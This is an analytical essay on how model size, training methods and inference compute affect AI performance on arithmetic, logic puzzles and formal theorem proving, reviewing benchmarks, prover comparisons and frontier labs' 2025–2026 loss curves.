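Reducing a model's error rate per step tenfold lets it complete a derivation about ten times as long with the same chance of success. On a test of single steps, an improvement in accuracy from 99 to 99.9 percent adds less than one point, so progress would seem to have ended. The same improvement raises the chance of completing a 300-step proof without error from 5 to 74 percent.

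*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) measured this directly with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The researchers gave each model a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. At every turn they named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total without writing any intermediate reasoning. They tested Qwen3 models with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion.

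All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, yet the larger ones stayed accurate for many more turns. The gains showed no sign of shrinking with size, although four sizes are too few to fit a scaling law. Taking a vote among several answers did not reproduce the benefit of a larger model. This is some of the best evidence that size itself helps models apply a simple rule more reliably. However, even the 32-billion-parameter model fell below 50 percent accuracy within 15 turns. If its accuracy per turn were constant, it would be about 95 percent, which doesn't fit the model's near-perfect start.

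Accuracy in fact fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of errors. The larger that share, the more errors the model made at turn 100. Models with more than 200 billion parameters performed well when a long record was correct, but still did worse when it contained errors. Versions of Qwen3 that reasoned in writing before each answer did not have this problem. So p^k is too optimistic for a model whose earlier errors lead to more errors, and greater size alone did not fix this.

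Written reasoning also made a large difference when the model had to add many numbers in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 could add no more than six without it, while DeepSeek-R1, which has the same number of parameters, could add over 100 with it. Among the leading models of 2025, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80 percent accuracy, and Claude 4 Sonnet could add 432. If errors were equally likely at every step, these figures would mean accuracies of 99.99 and 99.95 percent per step. Almost no ordinary test could detect that gap, but it would let one model add five times as many numbers as the other. However, these models differ in much more than size, and adding numbers is easier than proving theorems, where the model must also choose the steps.

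### Whether smaller models could have given warning

Jumps that come from compounding should be the easiest to forecast, provided researchers measure small models finely enough. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, did this by sampling answers to each question until one was right, up to about 100,000 times. A model that needs 3,000 attempts has a success rate of roughly 0.03 percent, which an ordinary test would record as zero. In the invented table above, the success rates of the two smallest models, both below 2 percent, would have been enough to predict the jump. They are e^(−8) and e^(−4), so the exponent halves with a tenfold increase in size. The next three exponents should therefore be −2, −1 and −0.5, which give the 14, 37 and 61 percent in the table.

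With this method, Hu and colleagues predicted the programming score of a model with 2.4 billion parameters to within 0.05 percent before they trained it. This was a short extrapolation, since their smaller models included one with 1.5 billion parameters. On some other tasks, performance rose faster with size than their formula allows, and they found that errors compounding over several steps could not explain it. The method doesn't yet work on multiple-choice questions, where lucky guesses obscure how much small models can do.

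Forecasts on ordinary benchmarks have a mixed record. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reviewed existing data and found that task performance closely followed a linear scaling law in only 39 percent of cases. Apparently harmless changes to the set-up could completely alter the trend. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traced part of the problem to the wrong options in multiple-choice tests. On one science test, the log-probability of the correct answer correlated strongly with training compute for about 90 percent of questions. When the correct answer was compared with the other options, that share fell to 40 percent, because the probabilities of the wrong options also change as models grow. Switching to the Brier score did not help, which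 weakens the 2023 paper's advice to use smooth measures for forecasting.

When a model either learns a skill or doesn't, training one model at each size can't reliably warn that the skill is about to appear. Training many at each size can show how the odds of learning it are changing, but few laboratories can afford to do this with large models. Researchers can also look for early signs by fine-tuning small models on the task. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, used a known precursor inside very small networks to predict when each would learn to copy repeated sequences, typically about 15 percent of the training run in advance. This method predicts timing only within a run already under way, and only for a skill whose mechanism researchers understand, so developers can't use it to work out how large the next model needs to be.

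Whether progress in arithmetic and proof can be forecast therefore depends on why current models fail. If they can perform every step but make too many mistakes, their error rates on long derivations should show roughly how much they must improve to complete longer ones. If a derivation needs a step that none of the tested models ever gets right, even 100,000 attempts will all fail, and that result is as consistent with a size threshold just above the largest model tested as with one a thousand times higher.

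## What happens to symbolic reasoning when only size changes

The most direct way to measure the effect of size is to compare models that differ only in size. Huang and colleagues came close by training networks of up to 4 billion parameters on the same text, and found that larger ones learned rarer tasks. Repeating that with much bigger networks would cost too much for most researchers, so they usually test families of models that one developer has released in several sizes. Models in a family tend to share a design and much, but not always all, of their training data. If they are all trained on the same amount of text, the larger ones also use more training compute, so the comparison measures the combined effect of size and compute.

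### Fresh problems for a family of seven models

Questions from older tests often end up in training data, and a larger model can memorise more of them. Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *BeyondBench*, avoided this by generating new problems. Their 44 tasks include arithmetic and sorting (easy), number sequences (medium), and Sudoku, Tower of Hanoi and logic puzzles (hard). A program draws each problem from at least 10^15 possibilities and checks answers against every valid solution. The researchers tested 101 models, including seven sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Scores are in percent.

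| Qwen2.5 parameters | Easy | Medium | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 21.6 | 5.5 | 1.2 | 9.4 |
| 1.5 billion | 43.3 | 12.2 | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| 3 billion | 45.5 | 20.8 | 8.1 | 24.8 |
| 7 billion | 61.6 | 30.3 | 16.4 | 36.1 |
| 14 billion | 63.5 | 37.9 | 22.6 | 41.3 |
| 32 billion | 73.2 | 44.8 | 26.3 | 48.1 |
| 72 billion | 80.5 | 46.2 | 33.4 | 53.4 |

Every increase in size raised every score, with no apparent sudden jumps. Srivastava and colleagues conclude that the returns diminish, since the average rose by 27 points between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters but by only 17 between 7 and 72 billion. Much of that slowdown comes from the easy tasks, where the larger models have less room to improve. On the hard tasks, the gain was 15 points in the first interval and 17 in the second, even though size increased fourteenfold in the first and only tenfold in the second. But the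 odds of success (correct answers per wrong one) on the hard tasks rose sixteenfold in the first interval and only two and a half times in the second. Whether size is losing its effect therefore depends on whether gains are measured in points or odds, just as the appearance of sudden jumps depends on the measure used.

Other models in the same test show how much training matters at a given size. A 4-billion-parameter model from the next generation, Qwen3, averaged 58.6 percent, higher than the 72-billion Qwen2.5, although it wrote about ten times as many tokens per answer. Meta's 70-billion Llama 3.3 scored six points higher than the earlier Llama 3.1 of the same size. Training can also lower scores. A version of the 72-billion Qwen2.5 that Alibaba specialised in mathematics scored 12.6 percent on the hard tasks, below the ordinary 7-billion model. Comparisons between model families are rougher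 than those within one, however, because the benchmark adjusts its difficulty to how much text each model can output.

### Logic puzzles of increasing complexity

*ZebraLogic* (Lin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2025) varied the difficulty of a single task. Each puzzle describes a row of houses whose occupants differ in attributes such as name, drink and hobby. The model must work out who lives where from clues such as "the tea drinker lives in house 3" and fill in a grid. A puzzle with N houses and M attributes has (N!)^M possible arrangements, from 4 for the smallest puzzles to about 10^17 for the largest. The researchers generated 1,000 puzzles and gave credit only for a completely correct grid. The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved by three sizes of Llama 3.1 and by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

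| Possible arrangements | Llama 8 billion | Llama 70 billion | Llama 405 billion | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10^3 | 39.4 | 67.8 | 81.3 | 98.4 |
| 10^3 to 10^6 | 0.7 | 10.4 | 22.5 | 95.7 |
| 10^6 to 10^10 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 73.5 |
| Over 10^10 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 28.5 |

Models of every size become less accurate as the puzzles get more complex. Larger Llama models do much better than smaller ones on the simpler puzzles but hardly better on the complex ones. Lin, Le Bras and colleagues conclude that size alone can hardly overcome complexity.

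The zeros in the last row are weaker evidence than they seem. The largest puzzles have 24 to 36 cells. A model that filled each cell correctly 80 percent of the time, with independent errors, would complete a 30-cell grid about once in 800 tries, and the test has only 200 puzzles in this group. Scoring each cell separately might reveal progress that whole-puzzle scores miss, and the three Llama models' per-cell scores over the whole test rise with size from 13.7 to 28.0 to 45.8 percent. But the smallest model scored well below the roughly 25 percent expected from random guessing, which suggests that many of its answers were missing or unreadable. Part of the improvement may therefore come from following the required format.

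Written reasoning made a far larger difference on the complex puzzles. OpenAI's o1 solved 42.5 percent of the largest ones, more than R1. GPT-4o solved 0.5 percent, and only 7 percent even when the researchers let it try each puzzle 128 times and counted any success. An early version of o1 wrote about 5,300 hidden tokens per puzzle, ten times as many as GPT-4o. The experiment is good evidence that enlarging a model that reasons only briefly is a poor way to solve long puzzles. It provides little evidence about enlarging a reasoning model, because it did not test one at several sizes.

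### Whether size adds more to recall than to reasoning

A larger model could score higher because it reasons better or because it remembers more. To separate the two, Yang, Gao and Wu (2025), in *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, gave 15 models the same multiple-choice questions twice. Each model had to answer immediately with a single letter the first time, and reasoned in writing before answering the second time. They treat the first score as a measure of knowledge and the difference between the scores as the contribution of reasoning. These are some of their results on MMLU, in percent.

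| Model | Immediate answer | After reasoning | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 billion | 35.1 | 35.1 | 29.4 | 52.6 |
| Llama 3 billion | 52.4 | 55.9 | 35.9 | 25.9 |
| Llama 8 billion | 60.3 | 65.7 | 40.0 | 17.3 |
| Llama 70 billion | 81.1 | 82.4 | 38.1 | 7.2 |
| Qwen 32 billion | 79.5 | 81.1 | 33.9 | 6.8 |
| QwQ 32 billion | 77.7 | 85.6 | 54.6 | 5.5 |

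Between 8 and 70 billion parameters, Llama's immediate score rose by 21 points while the benefit of reasoning shrank from 5.4 to 1.3. Some of this decline is unavoidable, because a model that is usually right at once has fewer mistakes to correct. The fourth column allows for this by counting only the answers that were wrong at first, and its values also stop rising at about 8 billion parameters. In larger models, reasoning mainly improves by changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. QwQ, a reasoning model from Alibaba with as many parameters as the Qwen model above it in the table, corrected far more of its mistakes.

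The conclusion that size adds more to recall than to reasoning is plausible for MMLU, where many questions test facts, but two features of the method exaggerate the difference. A model can do some reasoning without writing it out, so its immediate score reflects reasoning as well as memory. The questions that a 70-billion-parameter model initially gets wrong are also harder, on average, than those an 8-billion-parameter model initially gets wrong, so correcting 38 percent of the harder set may take more skill than correcting 40 percent of the easier one. Yang and colleagues also note that they tested only multiple-choice questions and no model above 100 billion parameters.

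Reasoning may consist of several abilities that respond differently to model size. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained very small networks, with one layer by default, on invented facts about two groups of entities. In the composition task, the model had to combine two known facts, as when someone infers that Alice is Carol's grandmother because Alice is Bob's mother and Bob is Carol's father. In the analogy task, the two groups had the same pattern of relations, and the model had to match a given member of the first group to the member of the second that played the same role.

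As the researchers widened the network from 64 to 512, it learned composition sooner and more accurately. Analogy almost never appeared at a width of 64, was more likely at 128 and 256, and became harder to learn at 512. The result at 512 is not good evidence of a limit on large models. Adding layers also seemed to hurt analogy until they changed the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, and wider networks may need a similar change. The researchers also averaged only three random seeds per setting, which is few if some runs learn the skill and others never do.

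In *The Geometry of Thought*, Anderson (2026) compared the internal states of Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, using more than 25,000 chains of thought. He counted how many independent directions accounted for 95 percent of the variation in those states. For legal questions, the number fell from 501 in the smaller model to 274 in the larger one. It barely changed for science (237 to 235) and stayed at 501 for mathematics. Anderson infers that increasing a model's size reorganises its legal reasoning but not its mathematical reasoning.

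The measurement is too fragile to support that inference. It uses the model's state at the end of the prompt, before the model has written any steps. The value is exactly 501 in three of the eight combinations of subject and size, so the calculation may have hit a built-in maximum, which would make the mathematics result uninformative. The two models also come from different Llama releases. Even if their internal geometry is similar, that need not mean their ability is similar. On BeyondBench, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 averages 43 percent and the 8-billion-parameter version averages 24 percent.

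### Provers of different sizes

Formal proof is the clearest symbolic task, because a model can't succeed by guessing the final answer. Researchers mostly use two sets of problems written in Lean. The test half of miniF2F has 244 problems, from school competitions up to the International Mathematical Olympiad. PutnamBench has 672 problems from the Putnam, a much harder competition for North American undergraduates. A model gets credit for a problem if at least one of a fixed number of attempts is a valid proof.

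Three developers have each trained a prover in two sizes. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 has versions with 7 and 671 billion parameters. *Goedel-Prover-V2*, by Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025), describes versions with 8 and 32 billion. *Pythagoras-Prover*, by Leang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), describes a successor to that approach, with versions of 4 and 32 billion. The table gives the percentage of miniF2F problems each version solved.

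| Prover | Parameters | 32 attempts | Most attempts reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 7 billion | 75.6 | 82.0 (8,192 attempts) |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 671 billion | 82.4 | 88.9 (8,192) |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 8 billion | 84.6 | 90.2 (8,192) |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 32 billion | 88.1 | 92.2 (8,192) |
| Pythagoras-Prover | 4 billion | 86.1 | 89.8 (2,048) |
| Pythagoras-Prover | 32 billion | 89.8 | 93.0 (2,048) |

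Each developer's larger prover beats its smaller one. With 32 attempts, the larger model in each pair leaves about a quarter fewer problems unsolved, even though the DeepSeek models differ in total size by a factor of 96 and the other pairs by factors of only four and eight. Active parameters, the ones a model uses for each token, may explain why the gains are so similar. The larger DeepSeek prover is a mixture of experts built on DeepSeek-V3, with about 37 billion active parameters. That is only about five times as many as the smaller one has, which is in line with the other two pairs. Three pairs are too few to establish that active parameters are what matters for proof, but the pattern is a reason to distrust claims that an 8-billion-parameter model beat one "80 times" its size, since the larger model does only about five times as much arithmetic per token.

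Smaller models can match larger models' scores on these problems by making more attempts, but they use more arithmetic in total. The 8-billion-parameter Goedel prover needs 1,024 attempts to reach 87.9 percent, about the same score as the 32-billion-parameter version reaches with 32. Each of its attempts takes a quarter of the arithmetic, so the smaller model uses about eight times as much overall, assuming that attempts are equally long. The 4-billion-parameter Pythagoras prover needs 2,048 attempts to match the 89.8 percent that its larger version reaches with 32, which also works out at eight times the arithmetic.

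Changes in training have raised scores more than any of these changes in size. In February 2025, *Goedel-Prover* (2025) reported that a model with 7 billion parameters scored 57.6 percent with 32 attempts. About six months later, its successor scored 84.6 percent with 8 billion. To train it, Lin, Tang and colleagues generated easier versions of problems the model could not solve and harder versions of those it could, so that it always had something to learn from. They also started from Qwen3, a newer pretrained model, so their own training may not account for all 27 points. Letting the model revise failed proofs using Lean's error messages added about two more points at both sizes.

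PutnamBench leaves more room to improve. With 32 attempts per problem, the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek prover solved 22 problems, the 32-billion Goedel prover solved 43, and the 32-billion Pythagoras prover solved 48. At about the same size, the Goedel prover solved 86 when it had more attempts and could revise its proofs, and *Compile to Compress* (2026) raised the total to 110 by retraining it.

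These totals are far below the best results. Aleph Prover, a commercial system, leads the January 2026 leaderboard in *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026). It solved 500 problems with a spending limit of $100 per problem, 637 with $400 and 668 with $1,400. GPT-5, in a simple loop of ten tool calls, solved 28. By September, according to *Numina Fuse* (2026), several systems had reported solving all 672. On miniF2F, *Goedel-Architect* (2026) solved 242 of the 244 problems in a single run by having DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a general model, plan each proof and then refine the plan.

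These systems call a model many times, and their results depend on the model's strength, the system's design and the money spent on each problem, so they can't show how much size contributed. The two benchmarks are also no longer useful for detecting the next jump, because they leave almost no room for a larger model to improve.

### What small provers learn from large ones

Most small provers that succeed at formal proof were trained on the output of larger models, a method called distillation, so their success doesn't show that large models are unnecessary. Lin, Tang and colleagues built the first training set for their Goedel prover from proofs by both sizes of DeepSeek-Prover-V2, and the 671-billion-parameter version also supplied examples of how to correct failed proofs. Leang and colleagues then used the 32-billion Goedel prover to write the proofs in the initial training set for their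 Pythagoras prover, and a general model with 235 billion parameters helped create the problems. The 4-billion Pythagoras prover beats the 671-billion DeepSeek model, but it learned from that model indirectly, through Goedel.

A small model can overtake the large model it learns from because Lean filters out the large model's mistakes. Suppose the large model finds a valid proof in one of 32 attempts. Lean identifies that proof, and the small model trains on it without seeing the 31 failures. Over many thousands of problems, the small model trains only on valid proofs, which the large model could not produce reliably. It can then attempt harder problems, keep its own valid proofs and train on those too. In the last stage of training, Leang and colleagues found that teaching the 4-billion-parameter model with proofs from the 32-billion-parameter one was unstable, so they trained each model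 on its own proofs.

The closest comparison to a prover without this inheritance is the small system in *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026), which was built from scratch instead of adapted from a large pretrained language model. It solved 50.8 percent of miniF2F with 16 attempts, while the 4-billion-parameter Pythagoras prover solved 86.1 percent with 32. But it also used very little compute, over 10,000 times less than AlphaProof, so the gap doesn't isolate the value of inheriting from a larger model.

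Distillation affects the other comparisons as well. If a developer uses its largest model to train its smaller ones, the smaller models score higher than they otherwise would, and the benefit of size looks smaller than it is. A developer may also take more care over the data and training of its largest model, which would make the benefit look larger than it is. Without a full account of how each model was trained, nobody can tell how far a flat curve reflects a weak effect of size and how far it reflects distillation.

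The provers may also have seen miniF2F problems in training, since the test dates from 2021. When Leang and colleagues changed the problem statements but kept the general type of problem, every prover they tested did worse. The 32-billion-parameter Goedel prover fell 4.5 points to 83.6 percent, and the 4-billion-parameter Pythagoras prover fell 2.9 points to 83.2 percent. The smaller model had an advantage because its training included problems rewritten in much the same way. Still, drops of a few points are too small for memorised answers to explain most of what these provers can do.

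### From billions of parameters to trillions

These experiments show that size affects symbolic reasoning. They also show that a model can write formal proofs at competition level without having hundreds of billions of parameters, although a larger model may have had to be built first. They don't show what happens at the sizes a new public or private project would consider. The Qwen2.5 models span a 144-fold range of sizes, but the largest has 72 billion parameters, and a 5-trillion-parameter model would be about 70 times larger. The largest dense model in any of these comparisons, the 405-billion-parameter Llama, was tested only on the logic puzzles.

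A smooth curve up to 72 billion parameters does not exclude a jump at larger sizes. Tests of GPT-3's arithmetic that stopped at 6.7 billion parameters would not have predicted the sharp rise at 13 billion. Finer scoring can sometimes reveal a coming jump, but the published results for these families mostly count only complete successes. The evidence doesn't exclude a plateau either. The rate at which models correct their mistakes levels off as they get larger. This might continue, or it might reflect how little training these models had in written reasoning.

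Many of the largest models are also mixtures of experts, but most of the models in these comparisons are dense. If active parameters matter most for derivations, a model that stores 2 trillion parameters but uses 50 billion per token might handle long proofs much like the dense models already tested, while knowing many more theorems. If total parameters matter more, it would be far outside the tested range. A developer could find out by training two mixtures of experts that differ only in total parameters or only in active parameters, using the same data, the same reinforcement learning and no distillation.

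## What produced the advances in mathematics of 2025 and 2026

Controlled comparisons have used models much smaller than the largest ones, so the best evidence about the largest models is their record. In July 2025 they were solving olympiad problems, and by November 2026 AI had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The period is a rough natural experiment because developers changed model size, training methods and inference compute at different times. But they seldom changed only one at a time, and they keep many details secret.

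### From olympiad gold to the Riemann hypothesis

In July 2025, an experimental reasoning model from OpenAI and a version of Google's Gemini Deep Think each reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. Each solved five of the six problems within the contestants' time limit and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. OpenAI's researchers credited reinforcement learning and more inference compute, and Deep Think explores several lines of reasoning in parallel. The year before, Google DeepMind's systems had reached only the silver standard. People first had to translate the problems into the formal language Lean, and the systems took up to three days to solve some of them.

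In February 2026, a group of mathematicians published First Proof, a set of ten questions from their own unpublished research, and kept the answers encrypted for a short time. An unreleased OpenAI model and Google's Aletheia each solved about half of them. Aletheia is an agent in which Gemini Deep Think writes a proof, checks it and revises it, so it uses a lot of inference compute on each question.

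In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 produced a result on the Jacobian conjecture, a 1939 problem about when a map built from polynomials can be reversed by another such map. According to thezvi in *AI #172*, Fable 5 belongs to the same class as Claude Mythos, which was reportedly larger than any Claude before it.

The standard method for computing the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its frequencies, takes about n log n operations for a signal with n points. On October 6, OpenAI published AI-generated algorithms that take very slightly fewer. On November 24, it proved that, in the standard model of linear circuits, about n√(log n) operations are enough and no method can do better. For a million points, ignoring constant factors, that is about 4.5 million operations instead of 20 million. In the same month, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about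 how the prime numbers are distributed.

OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the number of parameters in their leading models, so evidence about size is indirect. One clue about the autumn results is that Pachocki says OpenAI's breakthroughs on open problems began with a model whose log-perplexity was about 0.76. GPT-6.2 Astra's is 0.761, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on figures that Kaplan published. The Fourier results probably came from that base model or one much like it, though this is inferred from the matching numbers.

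### Why GPT-4.5 disappointed

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, is the closest thing to a public test of size alone. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, it used about ten times as much pretraining compute as the models before it, and OpenAI then quietly retired it. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told the publication Transformer that he believed OpenAI had found it worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model.

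Kaplan compares models on the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. GPT-4.5 did improve on GPT-4o by this measure, scoring 137, ten points higher. But o1 scored 142.5 and o3 scored 149, with almost the same pretraining loss as GPT-4o. Users were comparing GPT-4.5, which had gained ten points from a bigger pretraining run, with models that had gained 15 and 22 points from reinforcement learning and longer thinking.

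Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) suggested that GPT-4.5 may have disappointed because a tenfold increase in effective compute was too small to produce impressive gains, or because OpenAI might not have done good enough reinforcement learning on it. The first explanation is plausible because each earlier GPT release had been about a hundred times larger than the one before.

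According to Epoch AI, OpenAI didn't give GPT-4.5 the training that had worked so well on smaller models because scaling up that training takes a lot of testing, which is slower and more expensive on large new models, and a lot of high-quality data, which takes time to collect. OpenAI was also under pressure from Anthropic, whose models were consistently better at coding. OpenAI chose to train a smaller model more heavily and released it as GPT-5.

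GPT-4.5 therefore shows that, in 2025, a developer with limited time and chips got more from training and thinking time than from size. It is weak evidence about what a large base model can do after the same reinforcement learning. xAI's Grok 4 is slightly better evidence against relying on scale alone. xAI pretrained it on more data than any other model at the time, yet Transformer reports that it was not markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspected that it lacked the algorithmic improvements that other companies had invested in.

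### OpenAI's loss, model by model

The table combines values from OpenAI's text, the more exact values that 机器之心 reports, and comparisons by thezvi and Microsoft. All the losses are for OpenAI's own code.

| Model | Log-perplexity of the base model | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | – |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
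| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-5.2 | Little different from GPT-4 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | Similar to GPT-4.5 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Roughly 0.82 | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | – |

Apart from GPT-4.5, the loss barely changed between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later. It began to fall with GPT-5.3. thezvi concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from training after pretraining and from the shift to reasoning models.

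The olympiad gold of July 2025 came in the middle of this flat stretch, when OpenAI's released models were hardly better at predicting text than GPT-4. Such a large advance in proof at that time is the best evidence in the record for the view that training methods and thinking time matter more than size. It is not conclusive, because OpenAI's olympiad model was experimental and may have had a better base model than the released ones did.

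Pretraining research may also have continued while the loss stayed flat. If a developer finds a method that reaches the same loss with a fifth of the compute, it can train a better model for the same money or an equally good one for less. During these years OpenAI was short of chips and serving hundreds of millions of users, so it had a strong reason to choose the cheaper model. The gains from several years of better methods could then have appeared all at once when the company started using those methods to lower the loss, which would bend the curve sharply without any sudden discovery.

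### METR's estimate of the acceleration

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham measured the bend for METR. They plotted loss against release date for the 13 models for which OpenAI had published values, and fitted two straight lines with a break between them. The best fit puts the break in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and by about 0.156 a year after it, which is 7.1 times as fast.

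The fit excludes OpenAI's unreleased model, which has a lower loss than GPT-6.2 Astra at about the same date. Including it would have made the second line even steeper. METR estimates the acceleration at four to ten times, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

The estimate depends heavily on the starting point. Much of the early decline in loss came from the 0.08 drop between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. From GPT-4 to o3, loss fell by only about 0.01 in two years, so starting the first line at GPT-4 would give an acceleration far greater than sevenfold. The second line also covers only about nine months. The direction of the change is therefore much more certain than the sevenfold figure.

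Steady growth in compute cannot explain the bend, because under the scaling law it should reduce loss by less and less. Something else had to change for the fall to become steeper, such as the pace at which OpenAI added compute or the quality of its methods.

METR also found that growth in capability scores did not speed up by anything close to the same factor. This is in tension with Pachocki's expectation that small drops in loss will bring larger leaps in intelligence as loss nears its floor. But it isn't a clean test, because reinforcement learning also produced large gains in the earlier period, raising scores without lowering loss.

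### Whether the curve is a measurement artefact

Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. thezvi, who reports the objection, doubts that Ord is right but considers it possible, since OpenAI admits that its sample of unseen code is small. Sampling error alone is an unlikely cause, because OpenAI tested every model on the same sample, and an unusually hard or easy sample would have affected them all in mostly the same way.

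OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published figures may not correct for this. Suppose a file takes 1,000 tokens under the old system and 950 under the new one. At 0.91 per token, GPT-4's total loss on the file is 910. A newer model that predicted the file equally well would have the same total loss over fewer tokens, or 0.96 per token, so it would appear worse. With this invented correction of 5 percent, GPT-3.5's loss would rise from 0.99 to 1.04, and the early decline to about 0.90 would be 0.14 instead of 0.09. The contrast with 2026 would shrink by about a third. But the change took place in 2024, so it could have flattened the first part of the curve without causing the later fall.

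The age of the code could also matter, because a model trained in 2026 has more code in its training data that uses the libraries and habits of 2026 programmers than one trained in 2023. If OpenAI's sample is fairly recent, newer models would predict it better even if it was not in their training data and they were no better at predicting code in general. OpenAI could check this by testing the same models on much older code.

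Anthropic's figures, which 机器之心 took from Kaplan's charts, offer a partial test because the company used different data. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, notes that only the shapes of the two companies' curves are comparable, since each company measures loss in its own units.

| Claude model | Date | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | – |
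| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 | – |
| Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Fable 5.2 | Autumn 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

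机器之心 describes Anthropic's curve as much steeper in 2026. Loss fell by about 0.018 a year from Claude 1 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and at a rate of about 0.043 a year, or 2.4 times as fast, from Mythos Preview to the unreleased November model. Because a second company also reached clearly lower losses in 2026, OpenAI's fall is hard to dismiss as an illusion. But Anthropic's acceleration was much smaller than OpenAI's sevenfold one, some of which may well be due to peculiarities of OpenAI's data or to the long flat stretch before it.

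### Larger runs or better methods

OpenAI attributes the steep fall in its models' loss mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, without saying how much each contributed. It also says that AI has made meaningful contributions to the design of its most recent models. GPT-4.5 used about ten times as much compute as GPT-4, and its loss was 0.034 lower (0.876, compared with 0.91). GPT-6.2 Astra's loss is 0.149 lower than GPT-4's. If every tenfold increase in compute lowered the loss by another 0.034, OpenAI would have needed about 4.4 such increases, or roughly 25,000 times GPT-4's compute, to achieve that drop through compute alone.

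No company has the chips for that. In late 2025, You told Transformer that he did not expect a new run at even a hundred times GPT-4's scale before 2027. GPT-4.5 may have been an unusually poor run, or its training data may have contained less code than later models' data. But even if each tenfold increase in compute had lowered the loss by twice as much, OpenAI would have needed about 150 times GPT-4's compute. Better algorithms and data must therefore have produced a large part of the improvement.

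Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far fewer. Leaked figures on the chips used for GPT-4 imply that its training took about 2 × 10^25 operations, so GPT-4.5, at ten times that, would have taken about 2 × 10^26. Most of the 2026 Claude models therefore probably used less than half the training compute of GPT-4.5, which disappointed people in early 2025. Fable 5.2 scores 42 points higher than GPT-4.5 on the AECI.

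Kaplan attributes this to algorithmic progress, which he thinks now accounts for most of the growth in capability. He considers it possible for a developer to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations in a single training run. He still thinks compute is perhaps the most important resource, because developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. The evidence is against the need for ever larger training runs, but companies that avoid them may still need very large data centres.

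A model can also be large and still stay within a limit on compute. By the 6ND rule, 10^26 operations are enough to train a model with about 900 billion active parameters on 20 tokens per active parameter, and a mixture of experts could have many more parameters in total. McCandlish said "most" models, so there may be exceptions.

In August 2026, OpenAI's largest planned training run was on hold while the company strengthened the security of its research, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. Such a run takes months, and reinforcement learning comes after it, so the Fourier algorithms of early October are very unlikely to have come from the largest model OpenAI wanted to build.

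### How much larger Mythos was

Mythos is the best candidate for an advance that came from model size. In documents that leaked in the spring of 2026, Anthropic described a new model larger than Opus, until then its largest class, and promised a step change in cybersecurity, according to thezvi's *AI #162*. Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?* placed Mythos in a new class of larger models, along with a massive new OpenAI base model code-named Spud. 机器之心's account of Kaplan's charts is consistent with this, since it describes the pretrained bases as growing from Haiku through Sonnet and Opus to Fable.

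Estimates of how much larger Mythos is than its predecessor are guesses. Mythos costs about five times as much to use, and some observers infer from this that it has about five times as many parameters. But a company can also charge more because chips are scarce or because customers will pay, and price is a better guide to the number of active parameters than to the total.

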